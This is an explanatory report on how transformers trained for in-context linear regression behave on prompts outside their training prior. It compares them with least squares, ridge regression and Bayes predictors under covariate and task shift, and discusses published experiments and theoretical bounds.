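# How transformers trained for in-context regression behave on prompts outside their training prior

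## How an in-context regressor is trained and tested

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. Large language models made this ability widely known. GPT-3, for example, can translate a French word into English after being given a few other French words with their translations. Such models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence and, at each position, combines information from the positions before it. A transformer's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step and that then stay fixed. The examples in a prompt change only the intermediate quantities computed during a single run of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the examples as temporary data.

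In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can list the tasks that a huge body of text contains, so a correct answer may come from working out a new rule or from recognising an old one. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) replaced language with a well-understood problem, fitting a linear function to points. They trained transformers from scratch on simulated problems rather than text. The result is an in-context regressor, a model that takes input-label pairs and one further input and predicts that input's label without changing its parameters. The prior is the distribution from which the training functions are drawn. Because experimenters choose the prior, they can deliberately test how the model predicts outside it.

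### The prompt and the training loop

In one dimension a linear function through the origin is a slope: the label is y = wx. In d dimensions the input x is a list of d numbers, the function is a list w of d weights, and the label is the sum of the products of matching entries, written w·x. A prompt strings the examples together and ends with the query:

$$\big(x_1,\,y_1,\;\ldots,\;x_k,\,y_k,\;x_{\mathrm{query}}\big)$$

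With d = 1, the prompt (1, 2, 3, 6, 5) consists of two points on the line y = 2x followed by the input 5, whose correct label is 10.

Each training step begins with random draws. The program draws a weight vector w from the prior, draws some inputs, computes their labels and lays out the pairs in a row. At every input the model outputs a prediction that can depend only on the pairs before it, so a row of 41 pairs holds 41 regression problems, from one with no examples to one with 40. The program then squares the errors, averages them, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Next time it draws new functions. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

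$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(P^i)-y_{i+1}\big)^2\right]$$

where P^i is the part of the prompt with the first i pairs and the next input, M_θ(P^i) is the model's prediction, and the expectation runs over random functions and inputs.

Later work uses the configuration of Garg and colleagues as its reference point. Inputs and weight vectors both have 20 entries, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The labels have no noise. The transformer has 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters, which makes it far smaller than a language model. It trains for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, so training uses 32 million weight vectors, practically all different. To save time, training starts with 5 active input coordinates and 11 pairs per prompt, and reaches the full 20 coordinates and 41 pairs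 after 30,000 steps. The run takes about seven hours on one graphics card.

This training loop does not specify a method for fitting lines. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that a textbook method such as least squares is already an in-context learner in a loose sense, since it takes a data set and returns predictions. The transformer is unusual because it acquires its method through optimisation over many data sets.

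### Least squares and ridge regression

To interpret the model's predictions one needs known procedures to hold them against. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. In one dimension with two examples the formula is short:

$$\hat w = \frac{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}$$

For the points (1, 2.5) and (2, 4), which do not lie on a single line through the origin, least squares gives a weight of 10.5/5 = 2.1. In 20 dimensions with fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many weight vectors can fit perfectly, and least squares then means the one with the smallest norm. With 20 or more noiseless examples in general position, only the true weight vector fits perfectly.

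Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, and the solution is

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of X are the example inputs and y lists their labels. In the example above, a penalty of λ = 1 changes the estimate from 2.1 to 10.5/6 = 1.75. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, which costs accuracy when the labels are exact and helps when they are noisy. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression turns into least squares.

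### Why squared error leads to the posterior mean

There is a best possible predictor for any given prior, and a short argument identifies it. Take one fixed prompt P and let f be the prediction for it. Many functions may be compatible with P, so the query's label y is still uncertain. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\mid P\big]=\big(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid P]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y\mid P)$$

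The variance does not depend on f, and the other part reaches its minimum of zero when f equals the conditional mean of y. The training objective averages these errors over prompts, so predicting the conditional mean on every prompt minimizes it. This predictor, called the Bayes predictor, averages the label at the query over all functions in the prior, weighting each function by its prior probability and by how well it explains the examples. For linear functions, its prediction is the dot product of the posterior mean of w and the query input.

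Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) derive the Bayes predictor for two priors in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. When the weights are standard normal and the labels carry normal noise of variance σ², the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ². Zhao gives the general form λ = σ²/τ² for weights that each have variance τ². In the noiseless setting of Garg and colleagues, the penalty vanishes and the Bayes predictor is minimum-norm least squares.

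The other prior contains only a finite list of M weight vectors, all equally likely. The posterior mean is then a blend of the vectors on the list, in which the vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ gets a share proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

A vector that fits the labels poorly gets almost no weight. The estimate is always a weighted average of the M vectors, no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

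The two priors differ in their support, the set of functions to which the prior gives positive probability or density. A finite list has M points in its support. A normal prior's support includes every weight vector, however long, but training draws reach only part of it. In 20 dimensions, a standard normal weight vector has a typical length of √20, about 4.5, and fewer than one draw in 200 million is more than twice that long. A run with 32 million draws will probably never include such a vector. The sampled region is the part of the support that the training draws reached.

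Experiments are partly needed to determine which of these is "the prior" for a real training run. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained with few distinct vectors closely matched the finite-list predictor. With enough distinct vectors, the transformers' predictions were close to ridge regression instead, even though the finite-list predictor would have had a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, in several kinds of task, models similarly shift between a Bayes predictor for the training tasks and one for the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn.

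### What the model achieves on familiar prompts

Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the dimension, 20, so that a model that always answers zero scores about 1. On new prompts from the training distribution, their transformer's error is 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, while least squares has zero error with 20 or more. An error of 0.0006 means that a typical prediction is off by about 2.5 percent of the size of a typical label.

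With fewer than 20 examples, even the best predictor must make errors, because the examples contain no information about some directions of w. The transformer's error is still comparable to that of least squares, while simpler methods, such as averaging the labels of the nearest example inputs, do far worse. Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and computed how small changes to the query affect the prediction. The prediction changes fastest in a direction that aligns almost perfectly with the part of w that the examples determine, as it should if the model were computing a linear fit.

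The transformer's error is too low for it to be storing its training functions and looking up the closest one. Garg and colleagues simulated an ideal lookup that keeps all 32 million training weight vectors and always picks the best one for a new problem. Its expected error was about 0.22, hundreds of times the 0.0006 that the transformer achieves with 40 examples, because 32 million points are very sparse in 20 dimensions and the nearest stored vector is usually not close. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. It performed nearly as well as the model trained on unlimited functions, although the best lookup from those 10,000 vectors would have an error of about 0.5. Storing whole prompts is even less plausible, since the inputs of a 40-example prompt alone have 800 dimensions.

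So the model computes something from the examples. Garg and colleagues conclude that the transformer appears to encode an effective learning algorithm, "at least for the distribution used to generate the training prompts".

### Two kinds of change and three outcomes

A test outside the training distribution can change the inputs or the functions. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a different distribution, such as one that varies a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in the others, while the rule from input to label stays in the same class. Under task shift, the distribution of the functions changes, for instance to longer weight vectors or to curves. Zhang and colleagues formalize this distinction and add query shift, in which the query comes from a different distribution than the example inputs. They also count noise in the labels as a task shift, since no linear function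 then produces the labels exactly. Tripling every input is a covariate shift and tripling every weight is a task shift. Both triple the labels, but a model may respond to them quite differently.

Suppose a model is trained on noiseless data with slopes between 0 and 1, then given the points (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a query at x = 4. These points have a slope of 3, which never appeared in training.

| Outcome | Prediction at 4 | What it matches |
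|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 12 | A general algorithm, here least squares |
| Collapse toward the prior | 4 | The nearest function the prior allowed, slope 1 |
| Erratic failure | −2, say | Neither of these |

Real results often don't fit into one row. A prediction of 8 would fall between the first two rows, and the same model can extrapolate under a mild change but break down under a stronger change of the same kind.

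The three outcomes are indistinguishable on training prompts, as the toy case shows. Every training prompt with at least one non-zero example input determines a slope between 0 and 1. Suppose one procedure runs least squares, a second runs least squares and reduces any slope above 1 to 1, and a third runs least squares for slopes up to 1 and returns nonsense for larger ones. All three give identical answers on these prompts, so they have the same training loss and the same score on any test drawn from the training distribution, however large the test. Because the training objective does not favour any of them, which one training produces depends on the architecture and the course of the optimisation.

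This argument is weaker for a normal prior, but it still applies. Every weight vector has positive density, so in principle the objective covers all of them. But a prompt from a weight vector three times the typical length is so improbable that even a very large error on it would leave the average loss essentially unchanged, and such a prompt would not appear in a training run anyway.

Researchers have interpreted good in-distribution scores in two ways. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes one theoretical tradition that treats the trained model as an approximation to a Bayes rule and another that treats it as an algorithm run on the prompt. Both make the same predictions in the standard noiseless configuration, because the Bayes predictor there is least squares. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*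 (2025) argues that success on matched distributions does not settle whether the learned procedure works independently of the distribution. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also argues that strong in-context regression scores do not establish that the model has learned a generalisable procedure, and that the theory of why in-context learning succeeds is unsettled even for simple function classes.

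The test therefore has to use prompts on which the candidate procedures disagree, and it has to measure more than the error. Least squares itself does badly on some changed prompts, such as those with noisy labels and about as many examples as dimensions, so a large error there can be a sign that the model is still doing least squares. To account for this, Raventós and colleagues compute the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each reference predictor on the same prompts. A small difference from least squares on unfamiliar prompts is evidence of extrapolation, regardless of the error.

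## What Bayes' rule itself predicts when the prior is wrong

To judge whether a model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner on an unfamiliar prompt, we need to know what the Bayes predictor for the training prior would return on that prompt. A predictor built for the new distribution could do better, but the network never trained on that distribution. Some wrong priors pull every prediction back toward the functions they contain, but this is almost entirely false for the normal prior used in the standard experiments.

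### Large weights under a normal prior

Start in one dimension, with slopes from a normal prior of mean 0 and variance τ² and label noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule combines the prior with the examples into the posterior, the distribution over slopes given the labels. Its mean is the ridge estimate with λ = σ²/τ². If the true slope is w and the noise in the examples happens to cancel, this estimate is

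$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda}=w\cdot\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda}$$

Let τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and let the squared inputs sum to 10. The fraction on the right is then 10/10.25, or about 0.976. A true slope of 5 is five standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and only about one draw in 1.7 million falls at least that far out, but the estimate is still about 4.88. The fraction does not depend on w, so the predictor shrinks every slope by 2.4 percent, however unlikely that slope is under the prior. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.49, and a slope of 50 gives 48.8.

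The amount of evidence matters much more. If the squared inputs sum to 1, the estimate shrinks a slope of 5 to 4, and if they sum to 0.25, it shrinks it to 2.5. Zhao reads λ as a measure of how far to trust the examples. Noisier labels raise λ, and a wider prior lowers it. In several dimensions, the same shrinkage applies separately to each principal direction of the example inputs. Each direction has its own sum of squares s, and the estimate keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the weight in that direction.

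Without noise, λ is zero and the Bayes predictor is least squares. Least squares is scale equivariant, which means that tripling all the labels triples the prediction. (Ridge regression with a fixed λ is scale equivariant too, because its prediction is linear in the labels.) A longer weight vector should therefore only scale up the predictions and errors, and a fair test has to allow for the larger errors. With 10 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, the examples determine on average half of the squared length of w, and the squared error divided by the dimension is about 0.5. For weights three times as long it is about 4.5, and a model with that error would be doing as well as the Bayes predictor.

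The match with least squares also depends on a prior that treats all directions equally. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, work out the case of weights with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, where the penalty term λI becomes σ²Σ⁻¹. They show that the Bayes predictor's noise-free limit can differ from minimum-norm least squares when the examples don't determine all the weights. Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the prior, and the prompt contains a single example, the input (1, 0) with label 3. The first weight must be 3. Minimum-norm least squares sets the second weight to 0, while the Bayes predictor sets it to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 because the two weights were correlated in training. If the test functions lack that correlation, 2.4 is a poor guess, and the error remains until another example determines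 the second weight.

### The same data under a bounded prior

If the prior is instead uniform between −1 and 1 and nothing else changes, the posterior is the bell curve given by the examples alone, centred on the least-squares estimate with variance 0.025, but cut off at −1 and 1. For a true slope of 5, only the extreme tail of the curve remains, concentrated just below 1, and the posterior mean is 0.994.

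| True slope | Least squares | Normal prior | Uniform prior on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.88 | 0.99 |

This collapse toward the prior follows from applying Bayes' rule correctly, and it begins slightly inside the prior's support. When the true slope is exactly 1, the estimate is 0.87, because the posterior includes slopes below 1 but none above it.

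The two priors give such different results because the normal prior assigns the slope 5 a low density and the uniform prior assigns it none. Under the normal prior, the density at 5 is about 270,000 times lower than at 0, but the likelihood of the labels is e³²⁰ times higher for a slope of 5 than for a slope of 1, which far outweighs the low prior density. Under the uniform prior, the likelihood at 5 is multiplied by zero, so the posterior density there is zero whatever the labels are.

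Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general version of this contrast. They measure how far the posterior is from the true function by a per-example divergence between the data distributions that the functions imply. After T examples, the expected divergence is at most

$$\frac{C}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(w^*)}+O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

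where π(w*) is the prior density at the true function and C is a constant that does not depend on the prior. Because of the logarithm, rarity costs little. For a normal prior the first term grows with the square of the weight, and for a heavy-tailed prior only with its logarithm, a difference that Azizian and Hasan also test in trained transformers. When the prior density is zero, the error no longer vanishes however long the prompt becomes. The bound is only an upper limit, and ridge regression shrinks less than it permits: in the example above, the squared error that shrinkage causes falls as 1/T² rather than 1/T.

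A model trained on a bounded prior may also fail to collapse at the boundary because of its architecture, since collapse requires a nonlinear response to the labels. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz consider models whose predictions must be linear in both the labels and the query. For any zero-mean prior, the best such model is ridge regression with the prior's covariance in the penalty. A uniform prior on [−1, 1] has variance 1/3, so λ is 0.75 and the model estimates a slope of 5 as 4.65.

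### Prompts that no function in the prior fits

If the prior is the same uniform one but the labels have no noise, no slope between −1 and 1 fits either of the earlier points, (1, 3) and (2, 6). Every slope in that range then has likelihood zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

Experiments often use prompts that are impossible under the training prior. Garg and colleagues trained without noise, so their prior could not generate a prompt with noisy labels and more examples than dimensions, or a prompt from a curved function. If one treats the 32 million weight vectors from an actual training run as the prior, practically every new prompt is impossible.

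One remedy is to assume a little noise and let it shrink to zero. For the two points above, a slope w has a total squared error of 5(3 − w)², which is 20 at slope 1 and 31.25 at slope 0.5. Slope 1 has about 280 times the posterior density of slope 0.5 when the noise variance is 1, and about 6 billion times when it is 0.25. As the variance goes to zero, the posterior concentrates entirely on the allowed slope with the smallest squared error, which is slope 1, so the prediction at x = 4 is 4.

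A second remedy gives the opposite answer. Suppose the labels are exact but the prior also includes slopes between −10 and 10, with a tiny total probability ε. Only the slope 3 fits the two points, so for any positive ε the posterior puts all its probability on 3 and the prediction is 12. The prediction stays at 12 as ε shrinks to zero. Both this limit and the noisy-label limit agree with the original predictor on every prompt that training can produce. An explanation that attributes a collapse or an extrapolation to the model being Bayesian therefore also has to state whether it assumes noisy labels or rare slopes.

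When the labels are noisy, as they are in most of statistics, the posterior exists and the question is where it goes as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on a set that depends on the model, the support of the prior and the actual distribution of the data. The set can contain several points, and the posterior need not settle into any fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the points of the support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability density of an observation and the density under the candidate function. For regression with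 normal noise of mean zero and the correct variance it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-f_0(x))^2\big]$$

where f₀ is the true function and f is the candidate. The nearest function that the prior allows is thus the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the true function. Kleijn and van der Vaart need further conditions for this, among them bounded functions, a unique nearest function and enough prior mass around it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples to show why the usual condition on the prior's support is not enough. Maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting candidate and does no averaging over a prior, converges to the same nearest point, according to the review in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). So in the long run the pull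 comes from leaving the true function out, and the averaging has little to do with it.

The mean in this formula is taken over the inputs, so the nearest function depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a prior over two weights always sets the second to zero, and the true weights are (2, 3). If the two inputs have equal variance and no correlation, the posterior approaches (2, 0). If their correlation is 0.5, it approaches (3.5, 0), because the first weight then also captures part of the second input's effect. The range of the inputs has a similar effect when the labels follow y = x² and the prior contains only lines through the origin. The best slope is 0 for inputs spread evenly around zero, 0.75 for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1.5 for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2.

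Correct Bayesian inference can look unstable when two candidates in the prior are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads, according to the model, is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the coin is actually fair, both candidates are equally wrong. Each toss multiplies the odds between them by 4 or 1/4. After 100 tosses, a difference of 10 between the number of heads and tails is typical, and the posterior then favours one candidate by about a million to one. A regression prior with only the slopes −1 and 1 produces the same effect when the true slope is 0, because noise can push the estimate close to −1 on one prompt and close to 1 on the next. An experimenter could easily record this as erratic failure, although every prediction matches a function in the prior.

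All of these results describe what happens as the number of examples grows. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the Bayes predictor may be far from its limit and can still be averaging over quite different functions.

### When only the inputs change

For covariate shift the ideal answer is simple. If the prior draws weights independently of inputs, the posterior is

$$p(w\mid X,y)=\frac{p(w)\,p(X)\,p(y\mid X,w)}{\int p(w')\,p(X)\,p(y\mid X,w')\,dw'}$$

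and the input distribution p(X) cancels, as Kleijn and van der Vaart also note. The same function of the prompt is therefore optimal for every input distribution. Its output still varies with the inputs. In the noisy example with a normal prior, tripling the inputs raises the estimate of a slope of 5 from 4.88 to 4.99, and dividing them by three lowers it to 4.08, all from the same formula.

The inputs and weights must be independent in training. If the training prompts had paired large inputs with small weights, the size of the inputs would be evidence about the weights, and the Bayes predictor would make errors on test prompts that didn't follow that pairing.

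Whether a trained network computes this function on new inputs is a separate question, and here the theorem of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz applies. They prove that any model M* that minimises the expected squared error on training prompts satisfies

$$M^*(P)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid P]\quad\text{almost everywhere in the support of the training prompts}$$

"Almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of prompts with probability zero. The proof uses the same split of the squared error as before. A minimiser's average squared gap from the conditional mean must be zero, and a non-negative quantity can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The inputs in a prompt don't have to be independent of one another.

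The theorem does not cover inputs outside the training support, such as negative inputs after training on positive ones. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also distinguish changed inputs from added label noise. Noise changes the conditional mean from the least-squares prediction to the ridge regression prediction, so even a perfect minimiser of the training loss would no longer be optimal.

Normally distributed inputs have the whole space as their support, so the theorem formally covers any new input. This guarantees little in practice for inputs that are very rare in training, because a real network only comes close to the minimum loss. The shifts in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's experiments put much more weight on such inputs. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) ask what could guarantee good predictions outside the training support. They propose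 designing the network so that, like the Bayes predictor, it gives the same prediction when the examples are reordered. This rules out some bad solutions, but a procedure that ignores order can still cap every slope at 1 or make meaningless predictions for steep slopes.

### What a low training error guarantees

One can ask how far a small error in training limits the error elsewhere. Let p be the density of prompts in training and q their density in a test. Then

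$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(M-M^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,(M-M^*)^2\right]\le\Big(\sup\frac{q}{p}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(M-M^*)^2\big]$$

where M is the network's prediction and M* is the Bayes predictor for the training prior. The last expectation is the amount by which the network's training loss exceeds the minimum. In words, the squared gap to the Bayes predictor in the test is at most the gap in training times the largest density ratio. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) uses the same kind of condition for ordinary regression, where a largest ratio of 1 means that there is no shift. If only the weights change, it is enough to look at the densities of w, since the ratio for a prompt is an average of the ratios for the weight vectors that could have produced it.

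Take standard normal weights in 20 dimensions and halve them. The ratio is

$$\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}=2^{20}\,e^{-\frac{3}{2}\|w\|^2}$$

with its largest value, 2²⁰ or about a million, at w = 0. With 40 examples the transformer of Garg and colleagues has a normalised error of 0.0006, and the Bayes predictor has none, so 0.0006 is the training gap. The bound on halved weights is then about 630. A model that always answers zero would score 0.25. So the guarantee exists but is useless.

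Tripled weights have no such guarantee at all. Their ratio is

$$\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}=3^{-20}\,e^{\frac{4}{9}\|w\|^2}$$

which grows without limit as w gets longer and is already about 10²⁵ for a vector of typical tripled length. Widening a normal prior by even one percent makes the ratio unbounded.

Other bounds use a weaker condition, limiting the average of the squared ratio over training prompts instead of its maximum, although the simplest version also requires controlling the fourth power of the gap. This average is about 3,900 for halved weights and 8.6 for weights 20 percent longer, where the maximum is infinite. The average also becomes infinite at √2 times the original length, so these bounds still don't cover tripled weights. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) develops a bound of this type for in-context learning, combining the chi-squared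 divergence, which is the average squared ratio minus one, with the network's excess training risk over the Bayes predictor.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) replaces the ratio with a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is finite, about 8.8, between standard normal weights in 20 dimensions and the same weights tripled. But bounds of this kind multiply the distance by a limit on how fast the loss can change from one function to the next, and one cannot infer from the training error how fast a network's loss changes among functions it was not trained on.

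An infinite bound doesn't prove failure either. With a standard normal prior and no noise, the Bayes predictor matches least squares however large the density ratio is. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) shows that in ordinary regression, an estimator can keep nearly the same excess risk on a new input distribution even when the ratio is unbounded, provided it grows only polynomially. The ratio for tripled weights grows exponentially in the squared length of the weight vector, so that result doesn't cover this case.

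### Inside the support, outside the sampled region

The region sampled in training can be much smaller than the prior's support, as tripled weights also show. In 20 dimensions, the squared length of a standard normal weight vector has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.3. Tripling the weights raises the typical squared length to about 180, some 25 standard deviations above the training mean. These vectors are still in the support, but the chance that a single training draw is that long is about 10⁻²⁷. The longest of 32 million training vectors has a squared length of about 75, and roughly 99 percent of tripled vectors are longer.

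Halved weights have a squared length of about 5, which is unusually short but does occur in training. About one training vector in 3,600 is that short or shorter, which is nearly 9,000 over the whole run. A sampled region can also have gaps in the middle. Zhao points out that training on two families of functions doesn't automatically make a model competent in the rarely sampled space between them.

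Tripling the weights therefore tests how well a network approximates the Bayes predictor where it had no training examples. With a normal prior and no noise, Bayes' rule predicts perfect extrapolation to these weights, so any errors there would have to come from the network's approximation rather than from a prior that excluded such weights.

The table below shows what each reference predictor does on a prompt with more examples than dimensions. Unless otherwise noted, the training prior is normal with independent weights of equal variance.

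| Change in the test prompts | Least squares | Bayes predictor for the training prior |
|---|---|---|
| New input distribution | Exact without noise | Same function of the prompt as before, exact without noise |
| Longer weights, no noise | Exact | Identical to least squares |
| Longer weights, noisy labels | Correct on average | Shrinks by the usual fraction (5 becomes 4.88) |
| Longer weights, bounded prior, noisy labels | Correct on average | Stops near the boundary (5 becomes 0.99) |
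| Weights in a direction missing from the prior | Recovers them | Ignores that direction, and correlated inputs distort the other weights |
| Noisy labels after noise-free training | Fits the noise, worst when examples barely outnumber dimensions | Undefined, with least squares as the small-noise limit |
| More label noise than in noisy training | Fits the noise | Ridge regression with a penalty that is now too small |
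| Curved function, noise-free training | Best linear fit to the examples | Undefined, with least squares as the small-noise limit |

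## Prompts whose inputs come from a different distribution

In the standard noiseless setup, least squares and the Bayes predictor make the same predictions, so a transformer that does worse than least squares on inputs from a different distribution matches neither. The true weights in these tests still come from the prior, so collapse toward the prior can hardly occur. The remaining possibilities are extrapolation and erratic failure.

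Garg and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on their 20-dimensional transformer, with no further training. They averaged each error over 1,280 prompts and divided it by 20 as before, so the results are comparable with the usual errors of 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. They also rescaled the inputs to keep their average squared length at 20, as in training, except when testing scale itself. They concluded that the model is "quite robust to such shifts", though the individual results are more mixed.

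### Queries unlike the examples

Garg and colleagues placed all the example inputs of a prompt in one random orthant, the set of points that share one pattern of plus and minus signs, like a quadrant in the plane. They drew the query from the usual normal distribution, so it almost always fell in a different orthant, since 20 dimensions have about a million of them. Averaging the labels of the examples nearest to the query should work badly here. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, far below that of a baseline that averages the labels of the three nearest examples, so the transformer is not doing a nearest-neighbour lookup. The error of 0.004 is still nearly seven times the usual error, although Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch.

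The examples may account for more of this increase than the query does. Inputs from a single orthant don't average to zero. Their mean square is about 13 along the orthant's diagonal and 0.36 in every perpendicular direction, compared with 1 in every direction in training. The test also rules out a second shortcut, which estimates w by multiplying each example input by its label and averaging the results. This works on training inputs because their mean square is 1 in every direction. On orthant inputs it overestimates the diagonal part of w thirteenfold, and its error would be about 7.7 even with unlimited examples.

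In another test, the query repeats one of the example inputs, so the prompt already contains the answer. With 10 examples, the transformer's error on a repeated query was 0.001, while the best possible error on a fresh query averages 0.5. Its error on repeated queries was also 0.001 with 20 examples and 0.0005 with 40. Looking up the single nearest example would pass this test too. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would do worse, with an error of about 0.004 at 10 examples, because it shrinks the fitted labels along with the weights. The transformer's lower error is expected, since it was trained without noise.

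The opposite case is a query about which the examples give no information. The code for these experiments, *in context learning* (Tsipras and Garg, 2022), constructs it by taking a random query, removing its component in the span of the example inputs, and rescaling the remainder to the original length. The best prediction is zero, which gives an error of 1, and the transformer's error is close to that. Copying the label of some example would give an error of about 2. A model that always predicts zero would also have an error of 1, so the result is informative only because the same transformer answers repeated queries correctly.

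Garg and colleagues also changed the length of the query vector while leaving the examples alone. The error grew little when they doubled the vector's length or shrank it to a sixteenth, and rose slowly beyond that range. Much larger queries make attention concentrate on a few examples, a different problem that this report discusses later, together with large weights.

### Inputs stretched along some directions

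Skewed inputs were harder for the transformer. Garg and colleagues drew these inputs from a normal distribution with 20 randomly oriented perpendicular directions. The variance along the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i². After rescaling, it was 12.5 in the first direction and 0.03 in the last, a ratio of 400.

When the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, the least-squares error drops steeply at first because a few examples determine most of the weights that matter. The ten directions with the least variance together carry only 3 percent of the total. The transformer's error matches this drop up to 10 examples. The least-squares error then continues to fall, reaching zero at 20 examples, while the transformer's error levels off, in most cases at less than half that of the nearest-neighbour baseline.

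To find the weight along a squeezed direction, an algorithm has to amplify small differences between labels, and few training prompts required this much amplification. In an ordinary prompt with 40 examples, chance alone makes the mean square of the inputs roughly 25 times as large in the most stretched direction as in the least stretched. Under the skewed distribution, the ratio is 400 or more. The inputs can also be very uneven in ordinary prompts with exactly 20 examples, and at that length the transformer's error is 0.02 while least squares has none. The plateau may be a larger effect of the same weakness.

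The lengths of the inputs may also contribute. Rescaling keeps only the average squared length constant, and skew raises the standard deviation of the squared length from 6.3 to about 18. A skewed prompt therefore mixes unusually long inputs with unusually short ones, so it partly tests how the model handles changes in scale.

The transformer did much better when Garg and colleagues drew all the inputs, including the query, from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Least squares is then exact after 10 examples. The transformer's error was 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. Its error at 10 examples is close to the 0.02 it normally reaches at 20, so the number of examples it needs is about the number of dimensions the inputs span. From the eleventh example on, each new input is a linear combination of earlier ones. The textbook formula for least squares fails here because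 the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, and a procedure has to discard the redundant part of each input to avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues take the low error as a sign that the model contains a valid way of doing this.

The model may have had some practice on such prompts, because early training prompts, with only some coordinates active, contained linearly dependent inputs, though always along the coordinate axes. Garg and colleagues also trained models without this warm-up and found no qualitative difference in most cases, with or without a distribution shift. The exception was skewed inputs, on which the model trained without the warm-up seemed to do slightly better.

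Test inputs confined to a subspace are much easier for the model to handle than test inputs that fall outside a subspace it was trained on. A later section covers the second case.

### Larger and smaller inputs

Garg and colleagues tested scale by multiplying every input in the prompt, including the query, by a fixed factor. With 40 examples, the errors were 0.30 for a factor of 1/3, 0.013 for 1/2, 0.043 for 2 and 0.58 for 3. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that tripling the inputs is the worst case.

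This impression depends on how the error is normalized. The code by Tsipras and Garg divides the squared error by the dimension but doesn't correct for the size of the labels. When the inputs are scaled by some factor, the labels scale with them, so a model that always predicts zero would score the square of that factor instead of 1. If the published errors come from this code, dividing them by that score gives a fairer comparison.

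| Factor on all inputs | Reported error | Error of always answering zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.06 |

By this measure, the transformer does worst on small inputs. When inputs are a third of their usual size, it does worse than a model that always predicts zero, and a typical prediction is off by about 1.6 times the size of a typical label. When inputs are tripled, a typical prediction is off by about a quarter of the size of a typical label. Doubling the inputs increases the ratio the least of the four changes, but still multiplies it by about 18.

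Shrinking the weights to a third makes the labels just as small but does almost no harm, so small labels do not explain the failure at 1/3. The model also cannot merely be shrinking its predictions toward zero, because that could not raise the ratio above 1. The predictions might be about 2.6 times too large throughout, or they might bear little relation to the right answer. The average error is consistent with both, but either way the model clearly departs from least squares.

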